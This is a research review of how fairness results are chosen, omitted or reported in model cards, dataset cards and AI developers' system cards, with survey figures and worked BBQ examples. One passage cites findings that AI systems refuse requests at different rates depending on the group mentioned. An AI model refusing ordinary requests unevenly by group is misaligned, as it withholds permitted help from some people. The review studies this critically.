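| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
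| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |

Logistic regression was the least fair of the four by a factor of about two, but on one split it looked the fairest. Its accuracy on that split, 92.56%, would not have seemed odd to a reader because it was close to the average of 92.27%. Similarly, the neural network with the largest average gap, 10.78%, had the smallest gap on its best split, 0.69%.

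Every split produced a new model, so these results are for ten logistic regression models, not one. The model from the best split may have been fairer than the other nine, or it may have been just as unfair and looked fairer by chance on its test set of about 550 people. Testing all ten models on another set of records would have helped to separate these explanations, but Black and colleagues did not report doing so. Their results do show that a single split is a bad basis for choosing a type of model.

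Black and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 German credit records, but the evidence there is weaker. Logistic regression again had the largest average gap of the four models and the smallest gap on a single split, at 0.80%. But the four averages were close together, between 8.13% and 9.22%, and each test set contained only 200 people. Even if a model's true approval rate were 70% for both men and women, a test set with 100 of each would show a gap of about 5 points on average. Much of the measured gaps may therefore have been noise, and the order of the four models hardly matters.

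In a further experiment, they trained each model in one place and applied it unchanged in another, which is closer to what happens when a company sells a product. They trained and tested the four types of model on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69% to 30.63%, while its accuracy improved from 81.89% to 91.82%. Random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, at 1.02%, but its gap rose to 5.94% in the rural area, where the support vector machine had a gap of 2.68%. When they trained models on Californian income data and applied them in Tennessee, the gap grew for all four types, and the fairest type in California was not the fairest in Tennessee.

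A model card for the logistic regression model could truthfully give the gap as 8.69%. If the card named Suffolk County as the source of the test data, a careful reader would know that the figure might not hold elsewhere, but not whether the developer had also tested the model elsewhere and left out an unfavorable result.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that if no two applicants are identical, there is always a decision rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. The rule selects exactly the qualified people in the first dataset and everyone in the second. Nobody would use such a rule, but a developer could still publish both scores. Laufer and colleagues conclude that performance on data a model's builder has already seen cannot settle whether the model discriminates less than another, because that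 depends on how it performs on new people.

### Prompts

Language models give developers even more choices, because someone has to write the requests that produce the text to be judged. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model with downloadable weights, to describe a job applicant, tell a story about someone at work, explain a workplace incident, or write a personnel memo assessing a candidate. The person in each request was a Christian man, a Muslim man, a Christian woman or a Muslim woman, and worked as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. They collected 3,200 responses, using five wordings of each request, two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and five repetitions.

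A response counted as stereotyped if it contained any of 12 words, including "submissive", "radical", "emotional" and "quiet". The table gives the share of stereotyped responses, and each share is based on 200 responses.

| Request | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Tell a story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
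| Explain an incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Write a personnel memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

An auditor using a 5% threshold would have flagged all four groups in the stories and none in the memos. The order of the groups also changed, with Christian men having the highest rate in the job descriptions and Muslim men in the other three.

The word list is crude. It counts a story as stereotyped if it describes an office as quiet or a teacher's methods as traditional. Stories were also longer, at about 130 words compared with 100 to 115 for the other requests, which gave the listed words more chances to appear. The high rates for stories may therefore reflect their length and ordinary descriptions as much as prejudice. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses implied stereotypes, and they preferred it because anyone can check it. The list's crudeness weakens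 any claim that this model is biased, but not their argument that two auditors could follow reasonable procedures and publish opposite conclusions.

Even the memo result, which is under the threshold in the table, depends on which randomness setting is reported. At the less random of the two settings, 7% of the memos about Muslim men contained one of the words, which is over the threshold. At the more random setting, 1% did, and combining the two gives the 4% in the table. In a separate run with a fixed set of prompts, the highest rate for any group varied between 9.4% and 12.5% across repetitions.

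They found a similar instability in a model from the French company Mistral. They told it that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. In one version they added that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe disliked traveling. At the less random setting, the model chose Elena as the manager in 50% of its answers and Philippe in 26%, with the rest unclear. At the more random setting, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%, a difference of one answer, since there were only 50 answers at each setting. An auditor who used only one setting could have reported either a marked preference for Elena or no preference, depending on the setting.

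Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card mainly for classifiers. Vladimirova and colleagues argue that model cards and similar documents do not specify fairness tests in enough detail, and they propose an additional card that would list the prompts, settings and scoring rules. They concede that a developer could manipulate this card too, by picking prompts on which the model does well.

### Two truthful cards for one model

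The table shows how these choices look on a finished card for the hiring model from the first section. It gives two versions of the Metrics and Quantitative Analyses fields. Both describe the same model, the same 200 applicants and the same threshold, and every statement in them is true.

| Field | Flattering card | Unflattering card |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics: performance measures | True positive rate and false positive rate | Selection rate and precision |
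| Metrics: reasons for choosing them | Equally qualified applicants should have the same chance of selection, whatever their group | Selection rates determine who gets an interview, and precision tells employers how far they can trust a selection |
| Metrics: decision threshold | 0.5, the usual default | 0.5, the usual default |
| Quantitative Analyses: group A | True positive rate 80%, false positive rate 20% | Selection rate 50%, precision 80% |
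| Quantitative Analyses: group B | True positive rate 80%, false positive rate 20% | Selection rate 32%, precision 50% |
| Quantitative Analyses: conclusion | The model satisfies equalized odds | The model fails statistical parity and predictive parity |

Both explanations are defensible. The one on the unflattering card is supported by a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, described by Black and colleagues, that a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's is a sign of discrimination. Group B's rate is 64% of group A's, which is below that threshold.

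A reader of the flattering card cannot work out the missing figures, because they depend on the base rates (the share of qualified people in each group), which are not on the card. If the base rates were the same, precision and selection rates would also be equal. Many readers would probably assume that they are, and nothing on the card shows otherwise.

A reader of the unflattering card can also be misled, because the card shows that half the people selected from group B were qualified but not how many qualified people the model rejected. Of the 100 people in that group, the model selected 16 who were qualified and rejected 68. Its true positive rate for the group could be anywhere from 19%, if all 68 were qualified, to 100%, if none were. The reader could suspect the model of rejecting qualified people more often in group B than in group A, even though it selects them at the same rate in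 both.

Someone who knows the template well would notice that neither card lists all four of the error rates that Mitchell and colleagues recommended. The flattering card omits two and the unflattering card omits three. That reader would still not know whether the developer had calculated the missing rates, what the results were, or whether the developer had tried nine other splits of the data.

The template asks for confidence intervals where possible, and both cards omit them. Including them in the flattering card could let a reader work out the precision that the developer left out. The interval for group B's true positive rate would run from 58% to 92%. A rate of 80% has an interval that wide only if it comes from about 20 people, so the reader could deduce that group B had about 20 qualified people. The interval for the false positive rate would likewise reveal about 80 unqualified people.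 From these numbers the reader could calculate the base rate, and then the precision of 50%. The same method fails on the unflattering card, because intervals for selection rate and precision contain no information about how many of the rejected people were qualified.

### Legitimate choices

Neither card is proof of bad faith, since every developer has to choose which metrics to use. *I think this is fair* (2025) reports that experts have proposed 109 fairness metrics, with more than 20 in wide use, and that teams sometimes take theirs from their organization's standard set or reuse those from an earlier evaluation. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) describes interviews in which some practitioners had used no formal fairness metrics, while others had inferred fairness from general measures such as accuracy. A team that relied on accuracy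 would find that the hiring model is 80% accurate for both groups and might in good faith check nothing else.

Searching through many models for a fair one can be a duty. In the US, a person who sues over a decision procedure with unequal effects can win by pointing to an alternative that serves the business equally well and discriminates less. Laufer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a range of federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such alternatives while developing their algorithms. Equally accurate models often differ in how they treat groups, so a lender that trains ten and keeps the one with the smallest gap is doing what those regulators asked. The lender makes a mistake only if it publishes the gap from the test it used to choose the model, because that figure is likely to be too small. Testing the chosen model on fresh data would give a more accurate estimate, which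 the lender could publish without mentioning the other nine models.

The same goes for groups and prompts. A developer may leave out a race category of five people because the result would be meaningless or would endanger their privacy, although Simson and colleagues strongly discourage this. The maker of a tool that writes personnel memos has good reason to test it on personnel memos and not on stories. If the maker of a storytelling app published only the results for memos, the model card would be misleading even though the numbers were correct.

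Reporting every metric also creates problems. If a developer tested a model on all 109 metrics at the 5% level and none had a real gap, the developer should still expect about five false alarms, and a hostile reader could quote any of them. Where base rates differ, Chouldechova's equation implies that some gaps would be real and unavoidable, and a reader could mistake them for defects that could have been fixed. A developer could also bury the one result that matters in a long list while technically disclosing everything.

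Meding and Hagendorff had another reason to be wary of full reporting. Each metric rests on a moral assumption, and not every assumption suits every use. They thought that presenting a dozen metrics as equals makes fairness look like a matter of taste, so they recommended reporting only metrics that the developer can justify for the purpose at hand. But they also saw an advantage in reporting every metric, since this can expose moral assumptions that a shorter list would hide. They wanted developers who report them all to explain why they dismissed some of the results.

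## How model cards and datasheets are filled in on public repositories

Both cards for the hiring model gave results by group, but few published cards do, and many contain no test results. Nearly all the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the website with the largest public collection of machine learning models. Anyone can upload a model or dataset there, and its card appears on the same page.

### How the templates spread

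Google released its Model Card Toolkit in July 2020. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes it as a set of tools that can fill in parts of a card from records that other software keeps during development. Developers did not have to use it, and those who did still chose which results to include.

Hugging Face offered templates for dataset cards and model cards. Each card is a text file with a header for machine-readable details, such as which earlier model a new one is based on. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes the development of the dataset template and of similar documents for GEM, a benchmark and workshop on text generation. The paper reports that good documentation had seen "no widespread adoption even for the most popular datasets and models", and argues that projects that gather many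 contributions could require documentation with each submission.

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) notes that Hugging Face lets developers decide what to report. The company's model card template labels some fields as optional, including the citation and the glossary. The fields for test data, factors, results, and "Bias, Risks and Limitations" have no such label, but developers can still publish a model with them left blank.

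### The surveys of 2022

Two teams surveyed the site's model cards in 2022, when the site had less than a tenth as many models as it did two years later. Their figures are out of date, but they checked the cards in more detail than most later surveys did.

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, collected every card on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022. Only 21,902 of the 55,280 models, about 40%, had a card with anything in it. Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 378 cards and found that sections often lacked the content their titles described. About 52% of the sampled cards had a section on intended use, but 31% of the sample had left that section empty, so at most about a fifth described an intended use under that heading. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations.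 The researchers did not measure how many cards gave results by group.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, covered far more cards in less depth. They found that 32,111 of 74,970 models had cards on 1 October 2022, and used software to identify the sections by keyword. Developers completed the training section most often, in 74.3% of cards. Only 17.4% of cards had a section on limitations, and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section.

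Liang and colleagues remarked that the evaluation sections tended to give scores for a whole test set. They did not count the exceptions, and their method was badly suited to doing so. Their software removed all tables before analyzing the text, and developers would normally put results by group in a table.

They also found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.28 percentage points a week, after allowing for the type of model. They saw this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. The fall could also reflect newcomers putting less work into their cards, since the number of models was doubling every 22 weeks.

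Environmental impact was one of the few sections that became more common, although only 639 cards had one. In 542 of them, the text came from Hugging Face's own model-building software, which estimates a model's carbon emissions and automatically adds the figure to the card. Software could add fairness results in the same way, but it would need test data with group labels, and somebody would still have to choose the groups and metrics.

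### Dataset cards

Hugging Face's equivalent of the datasheet is the dataset card. One of its five sections, Considerations for Using the Data, covers social impact, biases and other limitations. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read 321 of these cards and found content under that heading in about 9%, compared with 68% for the dataset description. Because the site's template supplied all five headings, many cards had the right headings with no text under them.

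Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 7,433 dataset cards with any content in March 2023, when the site had 24,065 datasets. Another 6,578 datasets had an empty card. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had content in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, Considerations for Using the Data made up only 2.1% of the text. (The paper's discussion section wrongly gives this as the share of cards that have the section.)

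When dataset makers did discuss bias, they mostly described how they had collected the data or which groups were over- or underrepresented. The makers of one speech dataset, for example, warned that fewer than half of the speakers in most of its languages were women. This warning helps readers judge a fairness result based on the data. To work out which results a developer could have reported, readers would also need to know the groups in a dataset and their sizes, but Yang and colleagues did not count how many cards gave either.

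### Later surveys of model cards

Three newer surveys used different samples and methods. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had four people inspect the cards of 500 popular sentiment-analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. They recorded whether each of 39 elements in Hugging Face's template was complete, partial or missing. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, took 100 cards for many kinds of model and graded 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at Hugging Face's 500 most downloaded models, 498 of which had a card by then, and searched the cards for words associated with various risks.

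The table compares what these surveys and the earlier ones found about bias, ethics or limitations. It includes a word count that Liu and colleagues made while building their own system.

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random cards, July 2022 | A section on ethical considerations | 0.3% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
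| Liu and colleagues | 2,495 cards, October 2023 | The word "bias" or "biases" | 15% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models, August 2024 | Any information on bias, risks and limitations | About 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any mention of bias or fairness | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | Any word from a list about bias | 37% |

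These figures don't show a steady improvement, because the surveys measured different things. The two 2022 surveys were three months apart, but their figures differ by a factor of almost 60, mainly because one looked for a section on ethics and the other for a section on limitations. Kadasi and colleagues included many rarely downloaded models, since the 100 most popular of their 500 accounted for nearly all the downloads. Mamirov and colleagues used the most lenient standard, and noted that the cards that mentioned bias often did so superficially.

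The figure from Chae and colleagues probably overstates how many developers discuss fairness. In machine learning, "bias" also names a type of model parameter, so a purely technical description can count as a discussion of fairness. Another of their word lists, for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, includes "capabilit*", which would match a developer promoting a model's capabilities. Chae and colleagues found that developers who did address safety often relied on general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without saying how they had tested the model or what had gone wrong.

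None of these six surveys counted how many developers reported results by group. The sentence "this model may be biased" meets the criteria in most of them, but a table of error rates by sex and age could fail the criteria in several if it appears under the heading "Results".

### How many cards give results by group

The closest thing to a count of empty fields comes from Toma and colleagues, who tested whether a language model could tidy up existing cards. They started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only English cards with at least 1,000 words of description. After removing models derived from others, and all but one model from each organization, they had 48 cards. A Google language model sorted the text of each card into the sections that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, and the researchers corrected the result by hand. The middle column of the table shows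 how many of the 48 cards had no text for some of the fields that matter for fairness. The last column is for cards that a language model wrote from scratch.

| Field | Blank in original cards | Blank in generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that may affect performance | 15 | 17 |
| Factors evaluated | 27 | 19 |
| Decision threshold | 45 | 33 |
| Results for single factors | 14 | 20 |
| Results for combinations of factors | 44 | 41 |
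| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |

Only 4 of the 48 original cards gave results for combinations of factors, such as sex and age together. The 48 were among the longest cards for the most popular models, so the rate for ordinary cards is probably lower.

The figure for single factors is higher, with 34 cards giving results, but only 21 cards named any factor that the developers had evaluated. At least 13 cards therefore gave results without naming a factor, presumably overall scores. Even the 21 did not necessarily compare groups of people, because a factor can be a language or a type of microphone.

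The first two rows matter most for detecting omissions, because a reader can compare the two lists of factors. In this sample, 33 cards named factors that might affect performance, and 21 named factors that the developers had tested. At least 12 cards therefore named a relevant factor without reporting a test of it. Readers of those cards can see the gap, but most of the developers were not following a template that asked them to explain it.

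### Whether users reward a fuller card

Mitchell and colleagues expected users to press developers to fill in their cards, and popular models do tend to have fuller ones. In the survey by Kadasi and colleagues, the correlation between a model's download ranking and the share of template elements with complete information was 0.62. The makers of a popular model have more reason to document it, so this does not establish that the cards attracted the users. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, all of them heavily used, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of risk-related words, and the company that made the model was a better predictor.

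Liang and colleagues tested whether adding detailed model cards affects downloads. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, and the team uploaded them in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

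Downloads of the first batch of 26 models rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. Downloads of the second batch of 16 rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, and it would have reduced downloads in the comparison group too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a fuller card attracts users.

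It is even weaker evidence that users reward candor about fairness. Each new card took an average of 40 minutes to write, which is hardly enough time to run new fairness tests, and the researchers did not vary how much a card disclosed about bias. If users simply prefer longer cards, a developer can satisfy them by adding installation instructions. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models have in common, has a similar limitation. It measured the length of each card, which does not show whether the card explains the model's limits. Its researchers also read 18 popular cards and found that 12 had some content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

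### Cards written by language models

A language model can write a long card in minutes. Liu and colleagues built a system called CardGen that answers 31 questions about a model using its research paper and the description published with its code. For each question, the system

1. picks the sections of those documents that seem relevant,
2. drafts a provisional answer from the language model's general knowledge,
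3. uses the draft to search for matching passages, and
4. writes the final answer from those passages.

Human judges compared model cards for 50 models, ranking each original card against versions written by seven language models. On a scale from 1 to 8, where 8 is best, the original cards averaged 1.9 for completeness and Claude 3 Opus's cards averaged 7.3. Their accuracy scores were almost equal, at 6.7 for the originals and 6.6 for Claude 3 Opus.

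The answers about bias were less reliable than the rest. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how far the source passages supported the statements in each answer. Cards written by GPT-4 scored 86% for the summary of test results and 64% for bias, risks and limitations. Cards written by Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 64% and 32%. Yet both models' answers about bias scored over 90% for relevance to the question. Readers would therefore find a fluent, relevant paragraph about bias, but much of it might have no basis in what the developer had written.

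Toma and colleagues found the same problem even when the language model only had to rearrange existing text. It added unsupported material under Ethical Considerations in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards it copied the template's description of what the section should contain, and for DeepSeek-V2-Chat it added broad claims about safety practices. The researchers deleted these additions, but a developer in a hurry might leave them in, and a keyword survey would then count the card as covering ethics.

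For the generated cards in the last column of the table, Toma and colleagues removed each original card and gave the remaining files and any research paper to a newer Google model. They told it to write "Insufficient information" where the files had no answer. Three language models acting as judges found no factual errors in 26 of the 48 cards and between one and three faulty sections in each of the others, but nobody checked those verdicts by hand. Results for combinations of factors were still blank in 41 cards. Twenty-six of the documented models had a research paper, and when the researchers withheld it, that field was blank in all 26 cards.

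A language model that writes a card from documents can report only the tests described in them. If the developer tested the hiring model's precision, disliked the result and left it out of the paper, the generated card will omit that result too, even if the card looks complete. Liu and colleagues also warn that exaggerated claims in a paper can carry over into the card.

Generating model cards automatically may still expose tests that developers described in a paper but left off the card. The factors evaluated were blank on 27 of the original cards and 19 of the generated ones. Some of the difference may be invented content, but some probably comes from such tests. Comparing the card with the paper would reveal these omissions, but only because the developer had already published the results.

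### What a survey of cards cannot detect

Surveys, which are good at finding visible defects in cards, have found empty sections under correct headings, text that does not match its title, and cards that Liu and colleagues describe as minimally modified copies of others. These findings are enough to conclude that a voluntary template does not lead most developers to report results by group.

A survey counts a blank fairness section the same way whether the developer never ran the test, hid a bad result or reported the result in a paper, so a blank is not evidence that the developer is hiding results.

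Kadasi and colleagues went further and tested the models themselves, though for overall performance and not fairness. About 88% scored lower on three public datasets than their cards reported, and the researchers concluded that the developers had overstated their results. The evidence does not support this conclusion, because almost none of the cards named the original test data. The researchers had to use other data, on which models often do worse even when their developers reported honestly. One popular model they criticized for its low score was built for German but tested on English tweets. Picking the best of many scores would also lead to a drop on new data, so the drop alone does not show whether a developer did this.

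Completion rates can reward selective reporting. If a developer calculates many fairness results and publishes only the best, their card will count as having an evaluation section, a metric and a result by group. It will score higher than a card whose developer ran no tests and left the section blank.

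## What large AI developers report about bias

The largest AI developers publish documents far longer than the average model card, but devote very little of them to results for different groups of people. An uploader on Hugging Face may leave a field blank only because they lacked the time or data to run a test, whereas the largest developers have plenty of both.

### From model card to system card

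Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card for models with a single task, such as detecting smiles. It is clear what counts as an error in such a task, and a developer can count errors separately for women and men. A chatbot that writes essays, code and medical advice has no single error rate to break down by group. Its model is also only one part of the product, which may include hidden instructions and filters that block some requests, so developers began to describe the whole product in a system card. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Procope and colleagues for system cards that explain how a complex system works.

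Most of the added length concerns risks other than bias. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models released in July, and its table of contents runs to page 79. Everything from page 32 onwards deals with capabilities that could cause severe harm, mainly in biology and hacking, and with the safeguards against them. The section on bias is about 200 words and a chart.

Mamirov and colleagues compared documents that five large developers published in 2025. They described OpenAI's as strongest on safety tests by outside experts and on biological and cyber risks, and Anthropic's as the most detailed on the behavior of AI agents. They did not name fairness as an emphasis of any of the five. Their scoring scheme gives fairness tests 3 points out of 100.

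The kind of group-level results that developers report has also changed. Reuel and colleagues distinguish bias and representational harm, meaning stereotyped or demeaning output, from disparate performance, meaning that a model works less well for some groups. Only tests of disparate performance correspond to the disaggregated evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. A test for stereotypes would miss a chatbot that never produces them but gives worse medical answers to people who write in a regional dialect.

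Filters can also treat groups differently. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research that found AI systems refuse requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality or religion mentioned. They object that many fairness tests discard refusals as missing data, which makes a system that refuses requests about one group more often look fairer than it is.

### Bias tests in recent documents

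The table shows how much the documents differ. The entries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 are based on Vladimirova and colleagues' review of what such reports contain on bias.

| Document | What the developer reports about bias |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (2026) | One test, which compares answers to users with typically male and typically female names |
| Anthropic, a recent Claude system card | BBQ, a question-answering test that covers many groups, plus tests of political even-handedness and election integrity |
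| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | BBQ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Mainly a description of safety and review processes |
| Mistral, Mixtral (2024, open weights) | BBQ and BOLD, a test of how a model continues sentences about different groups |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 (2024, open weights) | Little or no explicit discussion |

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for what it calls first-person fairness. In the test, a user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. An older model, GPT-4o, rates whether the answers differ by name in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose the over 600 prompts because they had produced a lot of bias in another older model, GPT-4o-mini.

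OpenAI then divides the result by ten, because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary use. If harmful differences appeared in 5% of the test conversations, the chart would show 0.5%. OpenAI discloses the division, but the published number is an estimate of bias in everyday use, not the test result. Readers cannot check from the card whether a factor of ten is right for GPT-5.6. The text mentions no confidence interval, and it refers readers to the wrong chart, perhaps because OpenAI copied the passage from an earlier card.

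Comparing a developer's successive model cards can reveal tests that are no longer reported. OpenAI used BBQ for GPT-5, but the bias section for GPT-5.6 neither includes BBQ nor explains its absence. The remaining test compares only male and female names, so the section doesn't cover race, religion, age or disability. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI stopped running BBQ or ran it and left out the result.

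OpenAI does give reasons for retiring some other tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) announced the end of two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had scored so well that the tests were no longer informative. OpenAI also replaced two biology tests but published their results one last time, and a dated change log records that it later removed a chart from the card, so readers can follow all of these decisions.

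The bias test is harder to follow. In the GPT-5.6 card, it comes just before the part on severe harms. The Astra card has no bias section at that point, and its sections on safety, health, alignment and monitoring contain neither the test nor a note about it. OpenAI may not have abandoned the test, because it now spreads results over several documents. Its *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists the GPT-6.1 Terra card as an addendum to the Astra card, alongside separate updates for other models in the family. To tell whether a test has disappeared, readers must first work out which documents belong to which model.

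Anthropic's cards are more consistent, although their opening summaries contain little about bias. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the models performed similarly to earlier ones on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, or "bias and integrity". It described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 in the same areas. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it called the results of its standard safety tests "mixed" compared with Mythos 5, and the weakness it mentioned first was in handling harmful requests. These summaries compare each model with an earlier one, so readers have to find the scores later in the card to learn how biased it is. Such comparisons can also hide a gradual decline. If five successive models each score within two points of the one before, the fifth could be ten points worse than the model that preceded the first.

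Developers now also use the word "bias" more broadly, to include political bias. Anthropic's Claude card in the table has six pages on bias and integrity, of which about two cover BBQ and the rest cover politics and elections. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI's separate test of political bias scores answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as dismissing a user's viewpoint or volunteering the model's own opinions. These tests are reasonable, but a section headed "bias" may now contain few results for demographic groups.

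### How BBQ works

Parrish and colleagues published the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), or BBQ, in 2022. Its questions cover stereotypes about age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation, mostly as they exist in the United States. Each item describes two people and offers three answers: one person, the other person, or "can't be determined".

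An item in the style of BBQ might say that a 24-year-old and a 61-year-old were waiting for video interviews, and ask who was struggling with the software. This ambiguous version gives no evidence for either person, so the right answer is "can't be determined". The unambiguous version adds that the 24-year-old had asked for help while the 61-year-old was already logged in. The right answer is now the 24-year-old, and picking the 61-year-old follows a stereotype against the evidence. Other versions swap the two people or ask who was comfortable with the software, so a model can't get them all right by always choosing the older person.

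Each version has its own accuracy and bias score:

unambiguous bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that choose a person) − 1

ambiguous bias score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that choose a person) − 1]

Both scores range from −100% to 100%, and zero means no leaning toward or against the stereotype. A stereotyped answer raises the score even when it is correct, but the correct answer goes against the stereotype in half of the unambiguous questions, so a model that answers everything correctly scores zero. For the ambiguous questions, multiplying by the error rate brings the score closer to zero for a model that rarely guesses.

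The two versions can give very different impressions of one model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind, with these results:

| | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 980 | 875 |
| Answers that choose a person | 20 | 890 |
| Stereotyped answers among them | 16 | 490 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 87.5% |
| Bias score | 1.2% | 10.1% |

A developer who reported only the ambiguous questions could truthfully claim 98% accuracy and a bias score close to zero. The results on the unambiguous questions are worse. Suppose the 875 correct answers consist of 475 out of 500 (95%) where the evidence fits the stereotype and 400 out of 500 (80%) where it contradicts the stereotype. An employer using the model to summarize job applications would want to know about that 15-point gap.

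When the model guessed on an ambiguous question, it chose the stereotyped answer 16 times out of 20. The multiplication reduced its score from 60% to 1.2%, which obscures this pattern.

A model that always answered "can't be determined" would have perfect accuracy and no measurable bias on the ambiguous questions, but it would get every unambiguous question wrong. Readers therefore need the accuracy and bias scores for both kinds of question, preferably for each characteristic separately, because an average over nine characteristics can hide a strong bias in one.

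### The survey of 186 releases

Reuel and colleagues examined the reports that developers published with 186 models, along with 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who had tested other companies' models as well as their own. Besides bias and disparate performance, the researchers looked for information on sensitive content, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

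They scored each report on each of the seven topics from 0 to 3:

- 0 if it had no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "our model can exhibit" a problem
- 2 for concrete results without enough information about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the results

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. This gap is partly due to how the researchers found their sources. They included model releases even if the developer mentioned none of the seven topics. They found third-party studies by searching for tests on those topics and, apart from leaderboards, generally kept only peer-reviewed work. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will hardly ever score 0 for bias. The gap therefore shows that outsiders who test for bias describe their work much more fully than developers do, but it doesn't show that outsiders have tested most models.

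The headline figure of 0.77 is also hard to reconcile with other numbers in the paper. The average for release reports was 0.77 for academic developers, 0.56 for both companies and non-profits, and 0.36 for governments, so the average for all 186 must be lower than 0.77. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of models gives 0.56. The headline figure may include reports that developers published after release.

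Average scores for bias differed widely between companies. Google's release reports averaged 2.0, Meta's 1.5, OpenAI's 1.47, Anthropic's 1.22, Mistral's 0.27 and those of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, 0. Mistral averaged 1.36 on disparate performance, so a developer can evidently report one kind of fairness result and say almost nothing about the other. The highest average on disparate performance among the 16 developers shown was 2.33, for BigScience, a volunteer research project.

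Reuel and colleagues scored only what the reports contained and did not judge the quality of the tests. As with the surveys of Hugging Face cards, the scores therefore cannot establish whether a developer withheld results. A developer could score 0 because it ran no test, or score 3 after publishing only some of its results.

### Whether reporting on bias has declined

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers now report less than they used to, particularly on environmental costs and bias. Their quarterly figures fluctuate, however. The average score for bias was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023. But the third-quarter average covers only 11 models, which scored 12 points in total, and four fully detailed reports could account for all 12.

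Grouping the quarters by year removes some of the noise:

| Year | Models | Bias | Disparate performance | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply. Reporting on bias fell until 2024 and then stopped falling, although the 2025 average would drop to 0.42 without the strong third quarter. Reporting on disparate performance, the topic closest to the original model card, was low throughout and showed no steady trend.

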